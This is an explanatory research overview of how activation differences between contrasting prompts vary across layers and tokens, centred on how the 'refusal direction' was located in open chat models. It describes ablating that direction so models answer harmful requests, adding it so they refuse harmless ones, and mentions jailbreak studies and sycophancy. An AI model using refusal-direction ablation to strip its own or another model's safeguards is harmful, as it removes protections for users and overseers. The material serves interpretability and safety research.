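# How activation differences for behavioural concepts vary across layers and generation steps in language models

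## What is measured: activation differences by layer and by token

For each token it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. When a model is run on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, the average activations for the two sets differ. The size and direction of the difference depend on the layer and the token position. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, read these differences to detect a concept or predict a behaviour before it appears in the output, and edit them to change the behaviour. Both uses require choosing a layer and a token position, and the best choice for reading may not be the best for editing.

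### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how transformers work in terms that many researchers now use. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts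 the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token, though the word also covers the outputs of other parts, such as single attention heads. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues note, so a difference between harmful and harmless prompts that shows up at layer 20 may have been added at layer 5. They also point out that the stream's coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with all the weights that touch it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore mostly study directions in the space rather than single coordinates. The space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands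 in big ones. Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta used in much of the early work, has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

*Chat templates*, from the open-model hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a conversation with a chat model is still a single sequence of tokens. Special control tokens mark who is speaking, and the chat template sets which ones go where. Templates can differ even between models with a common ancestor. For example, one descendant of Mistral-7B has markers around the user's message, while another has a speaker label in front of it. Many templates also add tokens after the user's message to mark the start of the assistant's reply.

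The post-instruction tokens, which close the prompt, are useful for measurement because they are the same whatever the user asked. Before the first layer, the vector for such a token is identical in every prompt, except in models that add position information to the embedding. Any difference between harmful and harmless prompts at that token must therefore develop across the layers, as attention brings in information from the words of the request.

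A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, computing the activations of all prompt tokens in parallel, though each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. It then generates the reply one token at a time. The last prompt token yields probabilities for the first token of the reply. The software around the model picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again for the next. Each round is called a generation step, or decoding step. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the probability of a whole response as a product of the probabilities at each step, each conditional on the prompt and the response so far.

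The two sets of inputs differ only in what the researcher wrote until the second generation step, when they also begin to differ in what the model wrote. Once a model has begun to refuse, its context contains the words of the refusal, so an activation difference at step 20 may reflect those words as much as what the model will write next.

### The difference-in-means vector and the grid

Take N₊ prompts that show a concept and N₋ prompts that do not, and write h(l, i; p) for the activation at layer l and position i on prompt p. The difference-in-means vector is

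r(l, i) = (1/N₊) Σ h(l, i; p) − (1/N₋) Σ h(l, i; q)

where p runs over the prompts with the concept and q over the prompts without it. The vector has as many dimensions as the residual stream, and it points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it.

Many experiments use pairs, such as the same question with two opposite answers. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, subtract the activations within each pair and average the results. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that this gives the same vector as subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's. According to Braun, an early version of the technique used a single pair of prompts, and later work averaged over hundreds to get a cleaner estimate. Averaging reduces random variation between prompts but keeps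 all systematic differences, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts are longer or mention weapons more often, the vector will include those differences too.

One can also use the principal component of the differences (the axis along which they vary most) as the direction, or train a classifier and use its weights. Im and Li prove that, among all fixed vectors, the mean difference minimizes the expected squared distance between an activation without the concept, once shifted by the vector, and its partner with the concept. They also compared the three methods on seven multiple-choice behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal, for example, it reached 90 percent, against 80 for the classifier direction and 64 for the principal component. The theorem, however, covers only distances between activations,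 not the model's output.

Researchers can evaluate the formula at every layer l and position i, which gives a grid of vectors with one row per layer and one column per position. For Llama 2-7B-Chat and five token positions, the grid contains 160 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A layer profile shows how some measure of the difference changes across layers at a fixed position, and a step profile shows how it changes across generation steps at a fixed layer. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use normalized depth, which is the layer's index divided by the number of layers. Layer 24 of 32 and layer 60 of 80 both have a normalized depth of 0.75.

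Prompts vary in length, so comparing activations across them requires a convention for matching token positions. Counting back from the end of the prompt lines up the post-instruction tokens. In multiple-choice tests, the natural position is the token of the answer letter. For free text, which has no such obvious position, Hundia and colleagues compared three options: the last token of the prompt, the last token of the response, and the mean over all response tokens. Some researchers compute a separate difference vector at each generation step.

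### Measures over the grid

A grid of 4,096-dimensional vectors is hard to inspect directly, so researchers reduce the vector in each cell to a single number. The most obvious choice is the vector's length, or norm, ‖r‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Comparing norms across layers is misleading, however, because the activations themselves get longer from layer to layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, across the layers analysed, the norm of the residual stream grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

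*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests why. Suppose each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1. The expected squared length of the sum is L, so its length is about √L. To overwrite the sum, the next layer must add a vector of about the same length, or 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64. Real layers are not independent, but later layers must still add larger vectors to overwrite the sum.

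The scale then drops out again at the next step of the computation. In the transformers that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examines, every layer first normalizes the residual stream, that is, rescales it to a standard size, and only then reads from it. A difference of length 5 in a stream of length 10, and a difference of length 40 in a stream of length 80, therefore give the next layer much the same input. Raw norm would rate the later one eight times higher. A better measure divides by the typical length of the activations at that cell:

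relative norm = ‖r(l, i)‖ / mean ‖h(l, i)‖

Neither norm measures direction. To compare directions, researchers use the cosine between two difference vectors, r · r′ / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Vectors from different layers, such as r at layer 10 and r at layer 20, can be compared because all layers add to the same residual stream. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 indicates real overlap.

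Two vectors with a low cosine can still have similar effects on behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The pairwise cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt produced vectors that were clearly better at steering the model.

The two norms and the cosine all ignore how much activations vary within each set. If harmful prompts scatter widely, their average can lie far from the harmless average while the two clouds still overlap. The separability index d′ takes care of this. Project every activation onto the line through the two means, and call the means and variances of the projected values m₊, m₋, s₊² and s₋². Then

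d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

which is the gap between the means in units of the spread within each set. Hundia and colleagues first rescale the line so that the means fall at +1 and −1, which leaves d′ unchanged. Because the gap along this line is just ‖r‖, the index also equals ‖r‖ divided by the within-set spread. It is a close relative of the signal-to-noise ratio, one of many separation measures that researchers have tried. If someone multiplied all the activations at a layer by ten, the raw norm would rise tenfold, while d′ and the relative norm would stay put.

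Probe accuracy is the most familiar measure. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to tell from an activation which set a prompt came from. Its accuracy on new prompts shows how easy the concept is to read at that cell. When the two sets have equal bell-shaped spreads along the line between their means, and the probe's threshold is halfway between them, accuracy follows directly from d′. It is 69 percent at d′ = 1, 84 percent at 2, 93 percent at 3 and over 99.8 percent at 6. Because accuracy can't rise much further, its layer profile often flattens, and a plateau at 99 percent can hide large changes in d′. A trained probe can also be more accurate than d′ suggests, since it may use directions other than the line between the means.

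### A worked example with three layers

A hypothetical model has three layers and a two-dimensional residual stream. At a fixed position, the difference vectors, the typical activation norms and the within-set spreads along each difference vector are as follows.

| Layer | Difference vector | Raw norm | Activation norm | Relative norm | Spread | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
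| 2 | (3.6, 4.8) | 6 | 20 | 0.30 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 12) | 12 | 80 | 0.15 | 6 | 2 |

For layer 2, the raw norm is √(3.6² + 4.8²) = √36 = 6, the relative norm is 6/20 = 0.30, and d′ is 6/2 = 3. The difference peaks at layer 3 by raw norm, but at layer 2 by relative norm and d′, because the vector at layer 3 is twice as long as the one at layer 2, while the activations are four times as long and their spread is three times as large.

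The directions also change. The cosine between layers 1 and 2 is (1 × 3.6 + 0 × 4.8)/(1 × 6) = 0.6, and between layers 2 and 3 it is (3.6 × 0 + 4.8 × 12)/(6 × 12) = 0.8. The differences at layers 1 and 3, (1, 0) and (0, 12), are orthogonal, because the turns of about 53 and 37 degrees add up to a right angle. A plot of cosines between neighbouring layers would not show this and would suggest one direction that drifts a little. A probe that reads only along the layer 1 direction would not detect any of the mean difference at layer 3.

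### Whether the length of an activation carries the concept

Relative norm and d′ both cancel the overall scale of the activations, which would be a mistake if the scale itself carried the concept. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests this on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each model and dataset, it compares separate probes trained on the raw activations, on the same activations rescaled to length 1, and on the length alone.

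Dividing out the activation's length (its norm) barely changed the probes' scores. The raw probes scored between 57.6 and 92.8 percent, and the rescaled version never differed from its raw counterpart by more than 0.9 points. Probes given only the length scored between 45.2 and 57.9 percent, close to chance. The pattern holds even for Gemma-2-9B-it, where the length at the last prompt token varies far more from prompt to prompt than in the other models (a standard deviation of 53 percent of the mean, against 6 to 9 percent). So for the concepts in these four datasets, which did not include refusal or deception, the information lies in the activation's direction, and a researcher can divide out the length without losing much.

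The finding concerns the norm of an activation and does not carry over to the norm of a difference between activations. For example, a probe that uses only length cannot distinguish two activations of length 10 that point 60 degrees apart, but the vector from one to the other also has length 10. A small or large ‖r‖ can still be informative if it is divided by the right quantity.

Aparin and Gaintseva also recorded how norms vary by position, which matters for any comparison across tokens. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token of the prompt has a far larger norm than the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the norm is 140 percent of the mean across all prompt positions, but 8 percent at the last prompt token and 12.5 percent over generated tokens. In most of the chat models, norms at a given layer stay nearly constant from one generated token to the next. A profile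 of raw norms across steps is therefore less likely to mislead than one across layers, provided it excludes the start of the prompt.

### Reading a direction and changing behaviour with it

The measurements described so far are correlational. A high d′ or an accurate probe shows that activations differ between two kinds of prompt, but not that the model's later computation uses the difference. The direction may be a by-product that no later layer uses, or it may track another feature that correlates with the concept in the chosen prompts. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues more generally that information can be readable from activations without having any causal connection to the output.

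A causal test has to intervene. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h(l, i) ← h(l, i) + α r

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Braun makes the addition at every generation step, so the altered stream feeds into all later layers and tokens. To score the result, he takes the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not, averages this difference over test questions at each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fits a straight line. The slope, called the steerability, measures how strongly behaviour changes as the strength increases.

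The relative strength of a steering vector of fixed length varies from cell to cell. In the three-layer example, a vector of length 6 is 60 percent as long as the typical activation at layer 1, 30 percent at layer 2 and 7.5 percent at layer 3. Comparing layers at one fixed length would favour the early layers because their activations are shorter. Norm also affects how much damage steering does. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed cosine with a concept direction and then varied only the length. At a cosine of 0.7, an extra 20 percent of length cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) from 152 to 84 times its normal value, with little change in the target behaviour. The text was ruined at both lengths. At a cosine of 0.3, perplexity barely changed, from 1.71 to 1.69 times normal. They steered only at a normalized depth of 0.75, so the result doesn't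 show how the trade-off changes with depth.

Ablation is the opposite intervention: the researcher removes a component of the activation, typically the part along the direction, and checks whether the behaviour weakens. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy in model replies, treats adding a direction as a test of whether it suffices to produce the behaviour, and ablating it as a test of whether the behaviour needs it. The study takes the direction from the layer where it is easiest to read and ablates it at every layer and every token position. This thoroughly tests whether the direction matters, but it cannot show at which layers it matters, because it leaves no layer untouched for comparison.

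In some clear cases, a probe can read information from a model's activations, but its direction can't be used to control the model. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) studies how models identify a sentence's controller (roughly, the noun that a later verb takes as its understood subject). Probes identified the controller more accurately than the model's own answers did. Either the output stage failed to use information that was present, or the probes had found a pattern that merely correlates with the controller's identity. Steering along a probe-derived direction had no effect at any strength tried. Replacing one sentence's whole activation with another's had an effect, but only at certain layers. The activations therefore contained something the model used, but the probe direction was evidently the wrong one for controlling it.

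Sycophancy is the tendency of models to agree with users. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), going along with a user and agreeing on the facts occupied distinct subspaces, so one could tell them apart from the activations. But a steering vector computed from both together could not affect one without affecting the other. This limit may be specific to interventions on the residual stream, since the paper cites some evidence that single attention heads allow finer control.

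Measures of the activation difference partly predict how well steering works. Braun and colleagues steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour, and found that datasets with a higher d′ responded more strongly and more reliably. Steering still moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. The size of the difference seems to be a poorer predictor when spread is ignored. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the separation of positive and negative examples and the quality of steering across 50 behaviours. It is unclear which measure this null result applies to, because the paper describes separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in how strongly the examples express a trait.

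Braun and colleagues used only layer 13, so their correlation across behaviours helps predict which behaviours will respond to steering there, but it doesn't show whether layer 13 was the right layer to steer. Testing that requires steering at each layer in turn, which takes much more computation than calculating d′. Hundia and colleagues needed 110 steered runs per behaviour to try five strengths at each of 22 layers, but they calculated d′ for all 22 from activations they had already collected to build the vectors.

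## Harmful and harmless requests: where the refusal direction was found in 13 chat models

Researchers who study refusal usually choose a layer by testing many and comparing the results, although steering at every layer takes a lot of compute. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard procedure in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed a difference-in-means vector between harmful and harmless requests at every layer and every post-instruction token. They then tested each vector's effect on refusal and kept one per model, which they call the refusal direction. Later studies have repeated the procedure on newer models.

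### The prompts and the candidate vectors

The 128 harmful training requests come from three public collections and ask for things like phishing ideas or ways to cheat in online exams. The 128 harmless ones come from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and include a request to describe two benefits of going to college. Another 32 requests of each kind are used for validation.

Arditi and colleagues dropped harmful requests that the model was likely to answer and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse from the validation sets. Harmfulness and refusal are therefore correlated in these data, and they acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Later work found a separate harmfulness direction. The two kinds of request also come from different collections, so the vectors may include differences in style.

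The number of candidate vectors depends on the chat template. In Llama-3's template, five tokens follow the request: a marker that ends the user's turn, three tokens that label the next turn as the assistant's, and a line break. That gives 160 candidates for the 8-billion-parameter version and 400 for the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80 layers.

### How the selection rule works

Generating and grading full replies for hundreds of candidates would take too long, so Arditi and colleagues looked only at the first token of the reply. Each model begins most of its refusals in one or two ways. The Llama and Gemma models usually write "I cannot", for example, and the Qwen models "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Let P be the total probability of the tokens that open these phrases, such as "I" and "As" for Qwen. The refusal metric is the log-odds of P:

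refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

It is 0 when P is 50 percent, positive when a refusal is likelier than not, and negative otherwise.

The researchers tested each candidate in three ways. First, they removed the direction at every layer and token on harmful validation requests and averaged the refusal metric. Second, they added the vector on harmless validation requests, at every token but only at the layer it came from, and averaged the same metric. Third, they removed the direction on harmless requests and computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the edit. This divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

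The selected direction is the candidate with the lowest refusal metric after removal, provided it meets three conditions. Adding it must raise the average metric on harmless requests above 0, so that refusal becomes more likely than not. The KL divergence must stay below 0.1, which rules out directions whose removal disrupts ordinary replies. The candidate must also come from the first 80 percent of the layers.

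The depth limit guards against a trivial solution. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the residual stream with that token's output vector. Near the end of the network, when the model is about to produce "I cannot", the stream probably already points partly along the output vector for "I". A difference vector from there could change the refusal metric just by making the word "I" more or less likely, regardless of what led the model to refuse. Arditi and colleagues wanted a higher-level feature, so they excluded candidates from these layers when selecting the direction. The 80 percent cutoff is a rule of thumb, and they did not measure where the problem begins.

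Removing the chosen direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the direction plays a causal role in refusal. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Only the addition test is applied at a particular layer, since removal acts on the whole network. The layer reported in the results is the one the vector was taken from, which may not be the layer where the direction has its effect.

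### The chosen layers and positions

The table shows the candidate direction selected for each model. Layers are numbered from 0, and the last column gives the average refusal metric on harmless requests after adding the direction.

| Model | Layers | Chosen layer | Normalized depth | Token position | Metric after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 24 | 15 | 0.63 | last | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 32 | 17 | 0.53 | last | 1.1 |
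| Qwen 14B | 40 | 23 | 0.58 | last | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | 80 | 62 | 0.78 | last | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | 32 | 20 | 0.63 | fifth from last | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | 60 | 37 | 0.62 | last | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 10 | 0.56 | second from last | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 14 | 0.50 | last | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 | last | 5.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | last | 2.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 80 | 21 | 0.26 | last | 5.2 |
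| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 12 | 0.38 | fifth from last | 7.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 80 | 25 | 0.31 | fifth from last | 0.1 |

Researchers often say that directions like these lie in the middle layers. The median depth here is 0.56, and in ten of the 13 models the direction is in the middle third of the network. Picking a layer at random from the permitted 80 percent would give a middle-third layer about 42 percent of the time, or in five or six of the 13 models. The tendency towards the middle is therefore probably real, though models from the same family are not independent cases.

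The three exceptions are the models with 80 layers. The direction is at depths of 0.26 and 0.31 in the two Llama models among them, and at 0.78 in Qwen 72B. The claim about middle layers therefore holds only for the models with up to 34 billion parameters. A model's family doesn't predict the depth well either, since the Llama-2 models have depths of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.26 from smallest to largest.

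The depth limit may also have prevented a deeper layer from being selected for Qwen 72B. The selected layer, 62, is the second-deepest that the rule allows.

The rule ranks candidates by the effect of removing them, and the best layer for removal can be a poor one for addition. Adding the chosen vector brought the refusal probability to only about 53 percent in Llama-3 70B (a refusal metric of 0.126), compared with more than 99.9 percent in Llama-3 8B.

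The best refusal direction was found at the last prompt token in nine models, the fifth from last in three, and the second from last in one. In the Llama-3 and Yi templates, the fifth-from-last token marks the end of the user's turn. In those models, activations for harmful and harmless requests already differ in a usable way at that point, before the tokens that introduce the assistant.

Later studies handle this variation in different ways. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) fixes its layers in advance, at normalized depths of 0.36, 0.625 and 0.75. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) steers with the vector from each layer and keeps the best one, but only at the last token. Searching every layer seems safer, because a depth of 0.36 is close to the chosen layer in Llama-3 8B but 33 layers before the one in Qwen 72B. The location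 can vary even among models trained with the same recipe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applied the same kind of filters to twelve such models, and no combination of layer and position passed the filters in more than five of them.

### Selection by activations instead of words

The refusal metric requires a list of opening words for each model, but a reply's opening words don't always show whether it is a refusal. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) points out that a helpful reply can begin with "I" and a refusal with "Here's why". Its method therefore ranks candidate directions by their effect on activations.

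It first finds the 10 percent of layers where the average harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine, and uses them as a yardstick. A good vector, when added to harmless requests, should make the activations in those layers resemble those of harmful requests. When removed from harmful requests, it should do the reverse. Each candidate's score is the sum of two cosines:

score = cos(harmless with the vector added, harmful) + cos(harmful with it removed, harmless)

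The highest score wins, subject to the same limits on KL divergence and depth.

Siu and colleagues compared this method with the original rule on eight models, most of them newer than Arditi's. They also paired it with a different edit, called affine, which acts at only one layer and sets the activation's component along the direction to its average on harmless requests instead of to zero. Each cell in the table gives the token position and then the layer, with −1 for the last token and −5 for the fifth from last.

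| Model | Layers | Original rule | COSMIC | COSMIC, affine edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 80 | −5, 25 | −5, 25 | −1, 32 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | −5, 11 | −5, 10 | −2, 14 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | −5, 12 | −1, 11 | −1, 12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | −3, 50 | −3, 49 | −1, 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | −1, 15 | −1, 15 | −4, 19 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 46 | none found | −4, 0 | −2, 21 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 | −1, 23 | −2, 23 | −2, 24 |
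| Gemma 7B | 28 | −1, 14 | −4, 14 | −1, 18 |

In the seven models where the original rule found a direction, the two rules choose layers at most one apart, but they choose the same position in only four of the models. For the two models that both studies cover, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B, the original rule gave the same layer and position as it did in 2024. The layer thus seems fairly stable for a given model, and the position less so.

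The type of edit makes more difference. With the affine edit, COSMIC selected a later layer in all eight models, usually one to eight layers later. One possible reason is that later layers can write the refusal signal back into the residual stream after a single-layer edit, which favours editing late. An edit at every layer does not have this problem. If so, the best layer depends on the type of edit as well as the model.

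Selection by similarity can fail, as it did in Gemma-2 27B. COSMIC chose layer 0, and when the vector from that layer was added, the model refused at most 3 percent of harmless requests, compared with 76 percent under the affine edit at layer 21. Siu and colleagues read activations at the input of each layer. At the input of layer 0, a template token has the same vector in every prompt, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts should be zero. A zero vector can still score well in this model because its harmful and harmless activations have an unusually high cosine similarity before any edit.

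Siu and colleagues note that in many of the chosen layers, the average harmful and harmless activations are still almost parallel. In ordinary aligned models, the cosine similarity between the two averages tends to be lowest in the second half of the network, which they take to be downstream of where the model forms its refusal. The best steering vector for refusal therefore often comes from a layer other than those where the two kinds of request look most different.

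Siu and colleagues discard last-token candidates from layers deeper than the median peak of the four earlier positions. In Llama-3.1 70B, candidates from those four positions score highest at layers 25 to 35, but last-token scores rise sharply after that range. Siu and colleagues suspect that these later scores are false positives, because an edit at the last prompt token strongly affects the activations of the adjacent first output token, even if it changes nothing earlier in the computation.

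Another test of COSMIC used a system prompt that told six models to refuse everything. Harmful and harmless requests then got the same reply, so the output could not help select a layer and position. When only the validation requests carried this instruction, COSMIC chose the same layer and position as before in 10 of 12 cases (six models with two kinds of edit each). When the training requests carried it too, the vectors came from two sets of refused requests, and results varied. Adding the new vector still made Llama-3.1 8B refuse 95 percent of harmless requests. In Qwen2.5 72B the rate was 1 percent, compared with 63 percent for a vector from training requests without the instruction. In the Llama model, at least, the activation difference between harmful and harmless requests must reflect more than whether the model refuses or answers.

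### The same layer before and after post-training

Chat models start as base models, which have only learned to predict text. Post-training then teaches them to follow some instructions and refuse others. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) applied Arditi's procedure to models before and after post-training.

| Model | Layers | Stage | Chosen layer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
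| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | base | 11 | −4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | supervised fine-tuning only | 11 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | final chat model | 11 | −1 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 24 | base and chat | 13 | −1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 | base and chat | 23 | −1 |

The layer is the same at every stage within each family. Siu and colleagues found the same layers with the original rule, 11 for the Llama-3.1 8B chat model and 23 for the Gemma-2 9B chat model. But for the Llama chat model, one group chose the last token and the other chose the fifth from last. Several positions probably score almost equally well, so small differences in the prompts determine which one is chosen. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the fifth-from-last token for the same Llama model and the last token for Qwen3-8B.

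The direction changes, although the layer stays the same. In the Llama family, the base model's vector has a very low cosine similarity with the vectors of both later stages. When Du and colleagues added the chat model's own vector, the model refused all the harmless test requests. The vector from the fine-tuned stage produced 98 percent refusals, and the one from the base model only 8 percent.

The low cosine could be partly due to the measurement, since the Llama vectors were taken at different token positions and the base model had a different template. But the base vectors also worked poorly in the Qwen and Gemma families, where the position was the same. Adding them made the Qwen chat model refuse 27 percent of harmless requests and the Gemma one 9 percent, compared with 68 and 75 percent for the chat models' own vectors.

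Arditi and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction already exists in base models and that models learn to use it during post-training. They took refusal directions from four chat models and compared them with the activations of the corresponding base models. The cosine similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.

The two findings are compatible. If a base model's activations for harmful requests lie further along the chat model's direction than those for harmless requests, its difference vector must have some component in that direction. That component can be small if the two sets of activations also differ strongly in other ways. Du and colleagues found that transfer from the chat model to the base model works. A probe or vector from a chat model may therefore be useful at an earlier stage of training, but one from the base model may not work in the chat model,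 even at a matching layer.

### Late layers and the opening words of a refusal

Arditi and colleagues scored candidate directions from the last fifth of the layers before ruling them out, but only on the first token of the reply, so the scores cannot show whether a late direction controls a whole refusal or just its opening words. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked at full replies as well, though for a different kind of refusal. He asked small models factual questions, many about events after their training data ended, and trained probes on the last prompt token to predict whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer.

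In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, the probe became more accurate with depth and was most accurate at the very end of the network, where it beat the best prediction from the question's text by 7.4 percentage points. The probe was therefore using information beyond the question's wording. Kazei then passed the probe's direction through the model's output stage to see which next tokens scored highest. The top ten were all versions of the word "as". The model's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe had largely learned to detect the upcoming word.

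He then added the direction once, after the last layer, just before the reply began. The test used 30 questions the model had answered wrongly.

| Strength, relative to the activation's length | Replies that open like a refusal | Replies that are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Doubling the strength from 0.9 to 1.8 did not change the share of real refusals. In the other replies, the model began as if to decline but then answered anyway. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations also produced refusals about a third of the time. The direction thus controlled the first token, and ordinary text generation determined the rest of the reply. A selection rule based only on the first token would have rated this direction almost perfect.

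The result is less clear in Gemma 2 2B. Its probe was most accurate at layer 19 of 26, and steering there produced refusals in up to 87 percent of cases, but only with steering vectors many times longer than the activations. With vectors shorter than the activations, the rate was 30 to 40 percent.

Models may also refuse differently when they lack knowledge than when a request is harmful. Kazei did not test whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared them in six models, using matched prompts. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of refused prompt were less similar to each other than activations for comparable prompts that the models answered.

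There is some direct evidence that late layers affect the wording of safety refusals too. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2 9B into components for different categories of request and edits them at single layers. Editing the component for harmful requests did almost nothing at layer 9 of 42 and had its clearest effect at layer 20, near layer 23, which Arditi's rule selects. Editing it at layer 31 still had an effect, but the remaining refusals became impersonal warnings that the request is dangerous, instead of first-person statements that the model cannot help.

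The direction that Arditi and colleagues chose for Llama-3 8B, from layer 12 of 32, does not appear to be tied to particular words in this way. With the direction removed, the model could still write a standard refusal sentence when the user asked for that exact sentence.

In the Gemma-2 9B experiment, the component for a second category of refused request already had a moderate effect at layer 9 and stayed about as strong through layer 31. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also computes a separate direction for each set of prompts that a model should decline. If categories of refusal have different layer profiles, the best layer for a set of harmful requests will depend partly on its mix of categories.

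## Judging a request harmful and refusing it: two directions at two token positions

Models usually refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, so the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues might represent harmfulness instead, as they acknowledge. Choosing the direction by its effect on refusal doesn't rule this out, because a vector that strengthened the model's representation of a request as harmful should also produce refusals.

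To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They studied chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families at two token positions: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, a few template tokens later. The model can attend to the full request from both positions, so any difference between them comes from what the model computes there, not from how much of the request it has processed.

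### Which cluster the exceptions join

The ordinary cases, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, served as two reference clusters. For an activation h from one of the exceptions, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares its cosine similarity with each cluster:

s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless)

A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. The two positions gave opposite results.

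| Exception | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | answered harmless | refused harmful |

Activations therefore group by content at the end of the request and by reply at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues plotted the comparison layer by layer for these two positions. They also checked the other post-instruction tokens and some tokens just before them, averaging the score over the middle layers. Both kinds of exception grouped by content in all the models only at the last request token. The averaged scores don't show the layer where this pattern begins.

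The grouping by reply is less surprising than the grouping by content. At the last prompt token the model is about to begin its reply, so the activations have to differ between refusals and answers at some layer. Zhao and colleagues also raise an objection to their own reading, which is that the activations at this token might still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly. If the model misclassified a harmful request as harmless, it would answer the request, and its activations would fall in the harmless cluster.

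Unlike the template tokens, the last request token varies from prompt to prompt. If most harmful requests in a dataset end in a word and most harmless ones end in a full stop, the difference vector at that position will partly encode punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports this problem in 71 of 75 training runs, where the token that ended the request explained the readings along the harmfulness direction. Clustering at this position is therefore weak evidence by itself, particularly if the answered and refused harmful requests come from the same collections and so end in similar ways.

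### Asking the model whether the request is harmful

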